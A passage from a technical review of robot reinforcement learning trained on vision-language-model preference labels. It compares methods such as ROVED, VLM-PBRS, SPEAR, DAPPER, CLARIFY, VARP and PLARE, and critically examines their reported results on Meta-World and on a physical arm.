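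ROVED first has the expensive judge label 250 pairs, and uses them to train both the reward model and some small extra layers on top of LIV. LIV then labels 128 pairs every 3,000 steps, and ROVED sorts these labels using RIME's two thresholds. It keeps the labels that roughly agree with the reward model, reverses those that contradict it most strongly, and sends up to 32 of those in between to the expensive judge per session. The judge's answers are also used to train LIV's extra layers further. An earlier version, *Preference VLM* (2025), used much the same procedure, with people labelling the doubtful pairs.

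On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer expensive labels. With Gemini-1.5-Pro as the expensive judge, it matched or beat RL-VLM-F on a few tasks, using 10,000 queries where RL-VLM-F used 20,000. Each VLM query took about five seconds, while LIV took less than 0.01 seconds. When Ghosh and colleagues sent the expensive judge random pairs instead of uncertain ones, ROVED did worse, though it sometimes still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels. When they stopped updating LIV, success rose at first and later fell.

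But ROVED treats a pair as doubtful when the reward model is fairly confident and LIV's label contradicts its prediction, not when the pair is nearly tied. If the reward model does not favor either of two recordings of a closed drawer, any label has a loss of about 0.7, counts as clean, and never reaches the better judge. Reserving the better judge for contradictions is sensible once the reward model has learned something. At the start, ROVED depends on the 250 reliable labels, which cannot help much if the better judge cannot rank those first recordings either. Ghosh and colleagues did not test ROVED without these labels.

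Consistent bias is even harder to filter out. Once biased early labels have taught the reward model to prefer smooth arm movements, a later label that correctly prefers a jerky arm pulling the drawer open looks like an error, and the filter may drop or reverse it. RIME and ROVED both measure agreement with earlier labels, so neither can independently distinguish correct minority labels from mistaken ones.

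### A judge that was wrong 46% of the time

Li and colleagues also trained agents on labels that three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, produced with RL-VLM-F's two prompts. For comparison, they trained agents on labels flipped at random at each model's measured error rate.

| Task and judge | Error rate | Return with the VLM's labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
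| Cart and pole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Cart and pole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row is surprising because a VLM judge barely more accurate than chance still trained an agent that could more or less balance the pole, while random flips at the same error rate led to complete failure. Li and colleagues explain that most of the VLM's errors were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at almost the same angle in opposite directions.

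A simple model shows that this could work. Suppose the judge guesses on close pairs and is always right on the rest. An error rate of 45.8% then means that it guesses on 91.6% of the pairs and labels the other 8.4% reliably. By the information bound, that averages 0.084 bits per label, about 16 times the 0.005 bits left by random flips at the same rate. The reliable labels are also for the pairs with the largest differences, which matter most for learning to keep a pole upright.

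The other rows don't fit as well. If the 32B model's errors were also guesses on close pairs, its agent should have done at least as well as one trained on random flips at 7%. It did much worse, and so did the 72B model's agent. The VLM's errors did less harm than random flips in only two of the six rows. Perhaps the larger models' remaining errors were consistent mistakes about particular states, which do more damage than guesses. Chance is an equally good explanation, because the results for the larger models come from one run each. On the soccer task, the agent trained by the 32B judge did better than the one trained by the more accurate 72B judge, but with one run per judge, this difference may also be due to chance.

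Li and colleagues also suggest that smaller, noisier judges can be more effective teachers, since the 7B model's cart-and-pole agent learned fastest. But that agent's final return was the lowest of the three, and final returns rose with the judges' accuracy. Li and colleagues support their claim that errors occur on similar images with only a few examples. Plotting the error rate against the difference in pole angle would show whether the claim is true.

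Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, yet RIME trained a robot to do several backflips in a row from 100 labels. If the errors had been random, those labels would have carried less than three bits of information in total, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. Either the students' mistakes were mostly on pairs that hardly mattered, or the hand-written reward was a poor guide to which clips were better.

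### When the policy finds the judge's mistakes

Some errors become more harmful as the agent improves, because the learning algorithm searches for the highest reward. If the reward model undervalues a state, the policy may only miss an opportunity, but if it overvalues a useless state that is easy to reach, the policy will go there and stay.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) makes this argument for rewards that a similarity model adds to a task's own reward. It defines a false positive as a positive reward for a rollout that did not follow the instruction. Such a reward makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, since the agent still has to go back and carry out the instruction. Building on an earlier analysis, the paper splits the agent's shortfall into two parts, regret and bias. False positives raise the upper limit on the bias, which allows more damage but does not prove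 that it occurs. False negatives leave the limit unchanged. The paper traces many false positives to cosine similarity, the measure that CLIP rewards use.

The distinction is less clear for rewards learned only from comparisons. Since these rewards have no fixed zero point, undervaluing an open drawer by 0.5 is the same error as overvaluing everything else by 0.5. The error matters if it gives some useless state a higher reward than the goal.

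New labels can sometimes correct the reward for an overvalued state. Once a policy starts to exploit that state, it appears in more of the stored images, and the judge can compare it with others. These later labels will lower the state's reward if the original ones were unlucky guesses, but they will repeat the error if the judge consistently mistakes, say, a hovering gripper for success.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, observed damage of this kind with small VLM judges. They gave the agent a reliable reward of 1 for every step on which the object was at its goal and 0 otherwise, then added RL-VLM-F's learned reward. The addition improved learning on opening a window and a microwave. It hindered learning on pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch, and some agents settled on poor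 policies even though the true reward was still available. When the two rewards are added, a false positive can receive more than success does. For example, if the learned reward is 0.9 for a hovering gripper and −0.2 for a pressed button, the agent gets 0.9 per step for hovering and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for success.

Label accuracy did not predict which tasks the learned reward would harm. On images from expert rollouts, the judges were right 55% of the time for the window task and 75% for the microwave task, where the learned reward helped, and 59%, 70% and 60% of the time for the three tasks where it hurt. Müller and Kudenko attribute the harm to wrong incentives from labelling errors, but they do not describe what the misled policies did, so readers cannot tell which false positives were responsible.

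### Adding a learned signal without changing the best policy

The main purpose of their study was to prevent this damage with potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999. The agent receives the true reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1. The potential $\Phi$ is an estimate of how promising a state is. In their system, VLM-PBRS, it comes from a reward model trained on a VLM's comparisons and squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9. The agent therefore earns a bonus for moving to a better-looking state, not for being in one.

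Adding up these bonuses over a rollout of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, cancels everything except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is defined as 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the rollout started, not on what the agent did. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best however bad the labels are. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.1 to a falsely high 0.9 gains 0.79. It then loses 0.009 for each step it stays there and 0.80 if it goes back.

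This guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether the agent finds it or how long that takes. To measure how label quality affects learning speed, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a scripted teacher on Meta-World's door-opening task. The teacher preferred the image with the door closer to its goal. If the door was in the same position in both, it preferred the one with the gripper closer to the handle. They then flipped labels at random to set the teacher's accuracy in advance, and trained 20 agents per setting, far more than most such studies.

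Higher label accuracy led to faster learning, and agents learned faster than with the true reward alone when accuracy was at least 60%. Below 50%, where the labels favour the wrong image more often than not, agents tended to do worse than this baseline at first but later overtook it, even when every label was wrong.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that the signal pointing away from the door helped because it made exploration more efficient. The baseline is also weak, since on their tasks many agents with only the true reward never reach the goal by chance and so learn nothing. An agent drawn towards the wrong states at least moves around, and once it opens the door by accident, it can learn from the true reward. The result shows that shaping is safe under very bad labels, but not that those labels contain useful guidance.

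The planted errors were also independent of each other and equally likely on every pair, unlike the real judge's errors. Ovis2, the 16-billion-parameter VLM that labelled the Meta-World images, chose the second image in 81% to 94% of queries, depending on the task. Müller and Kudenko asked about every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the second image about half the time.

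Their counts also show how accurate the judge was when it went against this habit. On the window task, about 90% of its rare votes for the first image must have been correct, although its overall accuracy was only 55%. On the button task, the share was about 75%. Asking in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would therefore have produced a much smaller but far more accurate set of labels on these two tasks. But on the drawer task, only about a third of the judge's votes for the first image were correct, so this would have removed the order bias and left labels that were mostly wrong.

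On the door task, Ovis2 was right 48.5% of the time, about what a judge would score by always choosing the second image. VLM-PBRS agents trained with these labels still did slightly better than agents with only the true reward, in line with the planted-error trial. This protection from wrong labels depends on a reliable signal for success, which is easy to get in a simulator. RL-VLM-F doesn't use one, so nothing in its reward can counteract the judge's error when a policy exploits it.

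## Training trials: choosing which pairs to compare and starting from a random policy

Most systems with VLM judges lack the reliable reward for success that protects VLM-PBRS, so they need better labels. They can choose pairs that the judge can tell apart or make the agent vary its behavior more. Researchers first developed both methods for human judges and tested them mostly with scripted teachers that fail on close pairs. SPEAR then combined the two for a VLM.

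### Comparing distinct skills

PEBBLE's exploration phase pays an arm for reaching new states, but one restless policy can visit many states without ever producing two clearly different behaviours. S-EPOA replaces this phase with skill discovery. Mu and colleagues give the policy an extra input $z$, a vector that selects a skill, and train it before the first query with the reward

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

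The first term is high when state $s$ is typical of skill $z$, and the second raises the reward when $s$ is rare overall. The agent gets the most reward when each skill visits its own set of states. One value of $z$ might keep the gripper low on the left, while another sweeps it across the table.

To choose queries, S-EPOA trains a small network $R(z)$ to predict the total reward that the current reward model would give to a rollout of skill $z$. It then scores candidate pairs by

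$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_A) - R(z_B)|\big)\,\big(1 + \text{Var}[\hat P]\big)$$

where $\text{Var}[\hat P]$ is the disagreement among the reward networks, and both terms run from 0 to 1. A pair with the largest possible gap and no disagreement scores 2, and so does a pair with no gap and the largest disagreement. A pair halfway up on both scores 2.25, so the rule favours a balance. It does not rule out a pair that the judge cannot tell apart. In the first session the gap also means little, because $R$ learns from a reward model that has not yet learned anything.

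Mu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that answers at random when the true returns of two rollouts differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average. With that fraction at 0.3, the teacher could tell apart 48% of the pairs S-EPOA chose on Cheetah, a running task, compared with 33% of the pairs chosen by disagreement alone. On Walker, the shares were 46% and 24%. The differences were much smaller for the four-legged robot, at 38% compared with 36% for walking and 29% compared with 25% for running.

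S-EPOA learned faster and more reliably than PEBBLE, RIME and two other methods in most of the tests, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from clearer queries. In the four-legged running task, skill training improved the results with either selection rule, and S-EPOA also learned faster when the teacher made no mistakes. More varied behaviour therefore helps even when the judge doesn't need clear pairs. The skill training that produced this variety took 500,000 to a million steps, while the PEBBLE baseline explored for 9,000.

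### A new policy for every round of queries

Kadokawa and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to improving one policy continuously, since each version behaves much like the last. After every update of the reward model, DAPPER stores the current policy and trains a new one from scratch. Each query then compares a rollout of the new policy with a rollout of an older one.

A second network, the discriminator, learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict whether the judge will be able to rank a pair. DAPPER uses its output $D$ twice. It adds the average predicted distinguishability from earlier policies, $R^D$, to the reward for training the new policy:

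$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D$$

Here $R^H$ is the reward learned from preferences, and $\beta$ is 0.6, so more than half of the weight goes to being different. DAPPER also picks the older policy with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$. Kadokawa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, and $D$ lies between 0 and 1, so the most distinguishable policy is at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the least distinguishable one. The choice of partner is therefore practically random, and nearly all of DAPPER's advantage must come from the fresh policies and the bonus for being different. Larger values of $\alpha$ produced more answerable queries, but agents learned less per query because the sampler kept picking the same easy comparisons.

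In the walking-posture task, Kadokawa and colleagues used a scripted judge that abstained whenever the difference in posture error was below a threshold. At the highest threshold, set where all their human participants could decide, agents trained on comparisons between rollouts of a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 queries. DAPPER learned it, but a version without the bonus for being different did not, because it produced too few answerable queries. DAPPER still beat the single-policy baseline when the threshold was zero and the judge could rank every pair. Variety therefore helped in some way beyond making pairs easier to judge, as it did with S-EPOA.

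Agents trained on GPT-5's labels did much better with DAPPER's pairs than with single-policy pairs, which GPT-5 labelled much less accurately. Within 1,000 queries, the best DAPPER policy had an average posture error of 0.005, the error a level robot would have if its height were off by 3 mm. The best single-policy agent had an error of 0.318, equivalent to 18 cm, so it had learned almost nothing. Each figure is an average over five runs.

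The judge in this trial, however, only had to determine the posture of a robot that could already walk. Hand-written constraints made every policy walk forward at about 1 metre per second without collisions, and the reward model received measured features such as body height and tilt instead of pictures. Retraining also depends on a fast simulator. With the published settings, each policy trains for 4.9 million steps before the next ten queries. This takes 12 to 13 minutes in simulation but would take about 27 hours on a physical robot acting 50 times a second.

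### Clear pairs in a fixed set of recordings

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by several of S-EPOA's developers, works with fixed collections of recordings, where the program can choose pairs but cannot produce new behaviour. It trains an encoder that turns each segment into a vector, so that the distance between two vectors indicates how easily a judge can rank the segments. One loss pushes the vectors of a pair apart if the judge chose a winner and pulls them together if the judge skipped the pair. This loss alone could place all the confusing segments at a single point, so a second loss also uses which segment won. It takes two labelled pairs at a time and makes the distances between the two winners and between the two losers small relative to the distances between winners and losers.

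CLARIFY then measures how often past pairs at each distance received an answer, and samples new pairs mostly from distances where answers were common. Among the pairs that remain, it picks those on which the reward networks disagree most.

A scripted teacher that skipped close pairs answered 76% of CLARIFY's queries on a dial-turning task, 47% of a plain baseline's, and 32% of those from OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement alone. On the hammer task, the shares were 63%, 50% and 13%. These figures support S-EPOA's proposition that selecting by disagreement favours near-ties. Yet OPRL's policies had a success rate of 57% on the dial task, against 14% for the plain baseline's, so the share of answered queries is a poor measure of a selection rule on its own.

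CLARIFY reached 77.5% on the dial and 83.5% on opening a drawer, where OPRL had 72.7%. When Mu and colleagues replaced its sampling with a rule that selects only pairs at the distances most likely to produce an answer, success fell to 61.3% on the dial and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweeping. They suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. A hundred comparisons of a fully open drawer with a closed one are easy to answer, but the later ones add very little information, and none of them shows that opening the drawer by a centimetre is better than leaving it closed.

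In a small test where the researchers did the labelling themselves, CLARIFY raised accuracy from 67% to 87% and the average return on a walking task from 266 to 421, over three runs. Better pairs still left a large gap on the hammer task, where CLARIFY succeeded 27% of the time and an agent trained on the same recordings with the true reward succeeded 72% of the time. Like any method for fixed recordings, CLARIFY also needs somebody to have collected behaviour worth comparing.

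### SPEAR: predicting whether the VLM will answer

Wu and colleagues built SPEAR on the same loop as RL-VLM-F, with single images as segments, but changed how it chooses pairs and how the agent practices early on. To choose pairs, SPEAR predicts before each query whether the VLM will give an answer.

The prediction starts from the VLM's own image encoder, whose outputs for the two images SPEAR compares in two ways. The first uses a single summary vector per image and records the difference, the product of corresponding entries and the cosine similarity. The second uses the separate vectors for the patches of each image. For every patch in image A, an attention step combines the patch vectors of image B to form the closest match, and vice versa. A patch with no good match shows something missing from the other image, such as a gap above a drawer. SPEAR keeps the average and maximum of these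 mismatches, along with similar statistics on how well the patches agree.

A small network uses these features to predict the probability $D$ that the VLM will answer. It learns from the VLM's previous responses and keeps learning as the agent reaches new situations. Because such networks are often overconfident, SPEAR regularly rescales the network's output to match how often the VLM answered recent queries.

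The second ingredient is the information gain from the theory section, which is high when the reward networks make confident but conflicting predictions. SPEAR multiplies the two:

$$\text{score} = D \times \text{information gain}$$

Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the first image in a pair is better. The information gain is 0.35 bits, but if the images are nearly identical and $D$ is 0.2, the score is 0.07. For a second pair, the networks predict 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the gain is only 0.08 bits. With $D$ at 0.95, the score is 0.08, slightly higher than the first pair's. Unlike S-EPOA's rule, multiplying by $D$ can exclude a pair whatever the networks predict, since a $D$ of zero makes the score zero.

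The highest-scoring pairs may still be nearly identical to one another, so SPEAR chooses each batch of 40 pairs both to score highly and to cover the range of available pairs. This addresses the weakness seen in CLARIFY's test with only the clearest pairs. SPEAR also uses the prompt described earlier, in which the VLM analyses each segment separately before comparing them.

The score does not account for accuracy, because $D$ predicts only whether the VLM will answer. In Wu and colleagues' audit of the drawer task, the models answered 2.3 times as often on the most distant frames as on the closest ones, but by the information bound, a query about the distant frames was about 60 times as informative. Multiplying by $D$ therefore penalises close pairs far too little. Predicting accuracy would require correct labels, which a system without a known reward does not have. Checking whether the VLM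 still prefers the same image after the two are swapped might serve as a rough substitute.

### A warm-up reward written by the VLM

If every stored image shows a closed drawer, no rule for choosing pairs will help. SPEAR therefore begins with a warm-up reward that the VLM writes as program code, following an earlier method, Text2Reward. The VLM receives the task description and a list of the quantities the program can read, and returns a function such as "minus the distance between gripper and handle". Wu and colleagues let the code use distances between objects but not the simulator's goal coordinates, so it can reward approaching and touching the handle but is not supposed to define success exactly.

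While the policy trains on this warm-up reward, SPEAR queries the judge and fits the preference reward. Once the warm-up return has stopped improving for a set number of episodes, the preference reward replaces the warm-up reward completely. A mistake in the warm-up reward's code can therefore delay the agent without distorting its final objective. VLM-PBRS instead protects the objective by adding its learned signal as a potential.

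After the switch, an agent that has learned to press its gripper against the handle may do nothing else, so its recordings become similar again. SPEAR counters this with relay exploration, in which the learned policy and a policy of random actions take turns within some episodes. The chance that an episode uses relay exploration is inversely proportional to the square root of the episode number, so it is a tenth as high at episode 100 as at episode 1.

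SPEAR's warm-up requires the positions of the gripper and the object, or at least the distance between them, whereas RL-VLM-F's reward needs only pictures. A simulator provides these numbers directly, but a physical system needs some way to track objects. For a crumpled cloth, where Wang and colleagues saw the main advantage of judging from pictures, it isn't clear which distances to measure.

### Results on six Meta-World tasks

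Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with four other methods, using five runs per task. SPEAR and RL-VLM-F used the same judge, InternVL3-78B, and the same schedule of 40 queries every 10,000 steps. The Text2Reward baseline trained on a VLM-written reward throughout. PEBBLE used exact labels from Meta-World's reward and chose pairs by uncertainty. The table shows the average success rate over the last tenth of training.

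| Task | SPEAR | RL-VLM-F | Text2Reward | PEBBLE, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 86.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% | 10.0% |
| Close drawer | 100% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| Press button from above | 67.0% | 17.9% | 53.7% | 41.2% |
| Soccer | 95.1% | 75.4% | 8.9% | 91.0% |
| Close door | 100% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 73.0% |
| Open window | 84.9% | 69.2% | 87.7% | 5.3% |
| Average | 88.9% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 51.4% |

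The fourth baseline, a similarity reward from BLIP-2, averaged 14.9%.

SPEAR beats RL-VLM-F by 23.8 percentage points on average, but about 70% of that lead comes from opening the drawer and pressing the button. Both methods nearly always succeeded at the closing tasks, which an arm may complete by accidentally bumping into the object.

SPEAR also had two sources of guidance, the code and the comparisons, while the other methods had one each. The two sources fail on different tasks. Text2Reward scored 8.9% on soccer, where RL-VLM-F did well, but did far better than RL-VLM-F on the button task. Picking the better of these two methods for each task would give an average of 75.0%, well below SPEAR's 88.9%, so combining the sources adds something that neither provides alone. On the window task, however, the VLM's code did slightly better by itself.

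RL-VLM-F's success rates in Wu and colleagues' re-run look poor next to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues reported 100% on the drawer with a different judge, but they tested the best checkpoint of each run. The re-run averaged over the last tenth of training, which is stricter because RL-VLM-F's success fell between the middle and the end of training, from 88% to 75% on soccer and from 81% to 69% on the window. Wang and colleagues also sent their judge 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, two and a half times as many as in the re-run. They started the gripper close to the object, which Wu and colleagues do not mention doing. Wu and colleagues also do not say whether they kept RL-VLM-F's original prompt. If they kept it, some of SPEAR's lead may come from the new prompt and not from the choice of pairs or the exploration.

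### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of SPEAR matter, Wu and colleagues ran two ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part at a time. They used a simulated judge because a VLM takes about 30 seconds per query, and the 4,000 queries in a million-step run would take about 33 hours. The simulated judge abstained and erred at rates fitted to their audit of five VLMs. In place of the number of frames between two images, it used the difference in Meta-World's true reward. The table gives success rates with standard deviations.

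| Variant | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of pairs** | | |
| Random | 1.1 ± 1.8% | 14.0 ± 15.9% |
| Uncertainty only | 3.3 ± 4.2% | 21.0 ± 19.0% |
| Distinguishability only | 21.9 ± 19.8% | 69.7 ± 24.3% |
| Both | 58.4 ± 23.8% | 80.7 ± 13.2% |
| **Exploration** | | |
| Baseline | 1.7 ± 2.5% | 24.8 ± 16.2% |
| Random actions in turn | 26.1 ± 21.6% | 73.6 ± 19.5% |
| Warm-up reward | 39.8 ± 17.8% | 67.0 ± 21.9% |
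| Both | 92.7 ± 8.9% | 88.3 ± 11.7% |

Most of the gain from choosing pairs comes from distinguishability. Selecting by uncertainty alone was barely better than selecting at random, which fits the theory that uncertain pairs are often too similar for the judge to tell apart. Adding uncertainty to distinguishability made agents learn faster. Halfway through training they reached 58.4%, compared with 21.9% for distinguishability alone. The gap at the end was 11 points, which could be chance because there were only five runs and their results varied so much.

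Without help in exploring, even SPEAR's own selection rule ended at a 24.8% success rate. Alternating with random actions raised this to 73.6%, about the same as with the warm-up reward. Random actions require no code or measured positions, so a system with only a camera could still get much of the benefit. The two methods also complement each other, since the warm-up reward leads the arm to the drawer and random actions vary what it does there. With both, agents succeeded 92.7% of the time halfway through training.

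It is less clear whether selection still matters once an agent explores well. The full method appears in both halves of the table, but halfway through training it scored 58.4% in one and 92.7% in the other. Identical systems would be unlikely to differ that much, so the selection trial probably used a weaker form of exploration, which Wu and colleagues do not specify. If so, they report no result for full exploration with random pairs. A warm-up that produces plenty of half-open drawers would make random pairs much easier to judge, and selection might then add little.

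The simulated judge also makes the method look better in some ways than a real VLM would. Its errors are independent, so it has no bias toward the second image or smooth movements. It also treats any difference in true reward as visible, so it can reward an arm for approaching a closed drawer, while a real VLM asked whether the drawer is open may abstain. This matters most early in training, where the ablations show the largest effects.

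### Where the saved queries come from

Wu and colleagues did use the real judge in one comparison of query counts. On the drawer task, with the warm-up reward switched off, they counted how many queries each method needed to reach a 30% success rate.

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Hours | 13.6 | 9.1 |

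SPEAR used 41% fewer queries than RL-VLM-F but got only 7% fewer usable labels. If RL-VLM-F's judge had abstained as rarely as SPEAR's, it would have produced its 729 labels from about 1,036 queries. Fewer abstentions therefore account for about 604 of the 680 queries saved, or nearly 90%. Each SPEAR label improved the reward model little more than a label from a random pair did. This is surprising, because a rule that selects informative pairs and avoids close ones should make each label more useful as well as increase the number of labels.

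The count may be too rough to show such an improvement. Since both methods make 40 queries per 10,000 steps, RL-VLM-F must have reached 30% success after about 410,000 steps. But in the main trial, it averaged only 11.3% success on this task at around 500,000 steps. The count probably comes from an unusually good run, or from the first time a fluctuating curve reached 30%, and one crossing per method is weak evidence.

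Multiplying the number of queries by the time per query gives 13.6 hours for RL-VLM-F and 8.4 for SPEAR, and training SPEAR's predictor at each of 24 sessions adds 0.8 hours in total. These figures exclude the time spent simulating the robot and training the policy. The saving also depends on the judge being slow. If the judge answered in one second, RL-VLM-F's queries would take 27 minutes, less than the 46 minutes needed to train SPEAR's predictor.

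### Why exact labels did worse than a VLM

PEBBLE got its preference labels from the true reward, so it never received a wrong label or an abstention, but it averaged 51.4%, below RL-VLM-F and far below SPEAR. Wu and colleagues do not explain this result. Several differences between the methods could account for it, so it does not establish that labels from a fallible VLM train agents better than labels from the true reward.

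The schedule in this trial allows only 4,000 queries in a million steps. Lee and colleagues, whose PEBBLE agents matched agents trained on the true reward, used at least 25,000 for the drawer task. The reward model here also learned from images, while the original used the simulator's exact state. PEBBLE's selection of uncertain pairs is unlikely to be the main cause, since it did slightly better than random selection in the ablation, though with a judge that abstains and makes errors.

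The exact labels may themselves have caused agents to fail. Meta-World's drawer reward includes credit for reaching the handle, so when both images in an early pair show a closed drawer, the label favors the one with the gripper closer to the handle. A reward model trained on few labels could learn this part well and the opening of the drawer badly, and its agent would then reach for the handle and stop. This would fit PEBBLE's results, since it did well on soccer and on closing the drawer, where pushing towards the object is most of the task, but failed at opening the drawer and the window. It remains a guess, because nobody has reported what the failed agents did. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem on the sweeping task, where their exact labels rewarded an unnecessary grasp.

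PEBBLE's score is therefore not an upper limit on what exact labels can achieve. The missing test is SPEAR with a scripted teacher in place of the VLM and everything else unchanged, which would show how much the VLM's mistakes reduce performance. The result does suggest that accurate labels are not enough. On the drawer task, PEBBLE's agents succeeded 10.0% of the time with perfect labels, while SPEAR's agents, trained with a flawed simulated judge and without SPEAR's exploration methods, succeeded 24.8% of the time. The shortage of useful behaviour seems to have limited both more than wrong labels did.

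### Three tasks on a physical robot

Wu and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on a physical robot, the left arm of a Mobile ALOHA, with a fixed colour camera at its side. The tasks were opening a drawer, opening a window and pushing a ball. Each episode had 50 steps of about one second each, and the gripper could move at most 2 cm per step. After every ten episodes, a much smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared 20 pairs of images on a local computer.

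| Task | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 18,200 | 720 |
| Open window | 16,600 | 660 |
| Push ball | 12,600 | 500 |

Training on the drawer task took about five and a half hours of robot time, not counting the queries, at one second per step with a five-second pause between episodes. It used far fewer steps than in simulation, where agents trained for up to a million. Restricting the workspace probably helped, because the arm had less space to explore.

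Wu and colleagues report when each policy converged, but give no success rates, number of runs or results for another method. They also do not say how the warm-up code obtained its distances from a single camera. The trial shows that the whole procedure can run on real hardware with a small judge, but not that choosing pairs or warming up helped.

The training also required human work, because someone had to put the object back by hand after every episode, about 364 times for the drawer. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so the same person could have answered all 720 queries in an hour or less. A VLM judge saves much more labour when the robot or a simulator can reset the scene.

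Exploration also put the equipment at risk, mainly through unsafe contact, such as the arm pushing hard against a handle. Wu and colleagues kept the gripper inside a safe region and subtracted a small penalty whenever an obstacle kept it from completing a commanded movement. The penalty discourages the arm from forcing its way, but a stiff drawer also stops a gripper that is pulling correctly, so the size of the penalty has to suit the task.

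## Training trials: changing what the judge sees and answers

SPEAR, S-EPOA, DAPPER and CLARIFY are all meant to send the judge better pairs. A designer can also keep the same pairs and change the query, by showing the judge more of each rollout or by asking for a rating or a ranking instead of a preference. Five training trials tested such changes. Most also changed something else, such as the loss or the contents of the replay buffer, so it is often hard to tell how much the new query contributed.

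### Drawing the path onto the last image

Two rollouts can end with the gripper in the same place after it has taken very different paths. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the path to the final frame. At the end of each episode, it projects the gripper's positions onto the camera's image plane and draws them as a line over that frame, bright yellow at the start and darker towards the end. GPT-4o compares two of these images using RL-VLM-F's two prompts, and its label applies to the whole rollouts.

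When two rollouts had nearly identical end states, the judge labeled 68% of pairs correctly with plain final images and 84% with the drawn paths. This raises the information bound from 0.10 to 0.37 bits per answer. The drawn paths also reduced wrong labels on other pairs, but they helped most when the two rollouts had similar rewards.

The plain images were at a disadvantage in this test because the reference ordering came from the rewards of whole rollouts, and a final frame doesn't show what happened earlier. RL-VLM-F queries its judge about single states and trains the reward on those states, so the judge doesn't need information about how the arm got there. The 16-point gain shows that showing the path helps a model judge whole rollouts, but not that a drawn line would improve labels on single states.

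The program needs the camera's position and focal length to draw the line. Objects can hide part of the path, and a flat drawing loses depth.

VARP's other change is to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VARP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of a rollout $\tau$ by the current policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. As written, the term raises the reward of whatever the current policy does, successful or not, although Singh and colleagues describe it as a guard against overvaluing unsuccessful behaviour. Even a small $\lambda$ can reverse the judge's preference when two rollouts are nearly tied. Suppose the judge prefers an older rollout to a current one 52% of the time. If training adjusts the two totals directly and $\lambda$ is 0.1 relative to the loss on this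 pair, the predicted probability that the current rollout is better settles at 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53.

The term nevertheless helped in the experiments that isolated its effect. Singh and colleagues tested it with a scripted teacher, without images, and report more stable learning and 20% to 30% higher returns on walking and running tasks.

With both changes, success rates on drawer opening, soccer and sweeping rose from below 50% to around 80%. Episode reward rose by about 27%, but it is the sum of the learned reward, which the new term raises directly, so the success rates are better evidence. Singh and colleagues did not train an agent on drawn paths without the extra term, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the gain in success. They also do not state how many queries the judge answered.

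### Three frames and no reward model

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) show the judge the first, middle and last frames of each segment. They considered one frame too few to represent the agent's behaviour and 30 too slow to query, but gave no figures for either claim. Their system, PLARE, learns from a fixed collection of 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. Gemini compared 10,000 pairs in about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair.

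PLARE then trains the policy directly on the labels, without fitting a reward model. It uses contrastive preference learning, which scores a segment by how likely the policy would have been to take the same actions:

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{\lambda S(B)}}$$

In the second formula, A is the segment the judge preferred. The constant $\alpha$ scales the scores, $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rejected segment. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with log probabilities in place of rewards. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones, so the recordings must already contain useful actions.

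The table shows success rates over four runs, along with the quality of Gemini's labels.

| | Drawer | Sweeping | Plate | Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLARE | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| RL-VLM-F, same labels | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| PLARE's method, exact labels | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| Imitating the recordings | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
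| Gemini's label accuracy | 70.0% | 69.4% | 80.7% | 70.0% | |
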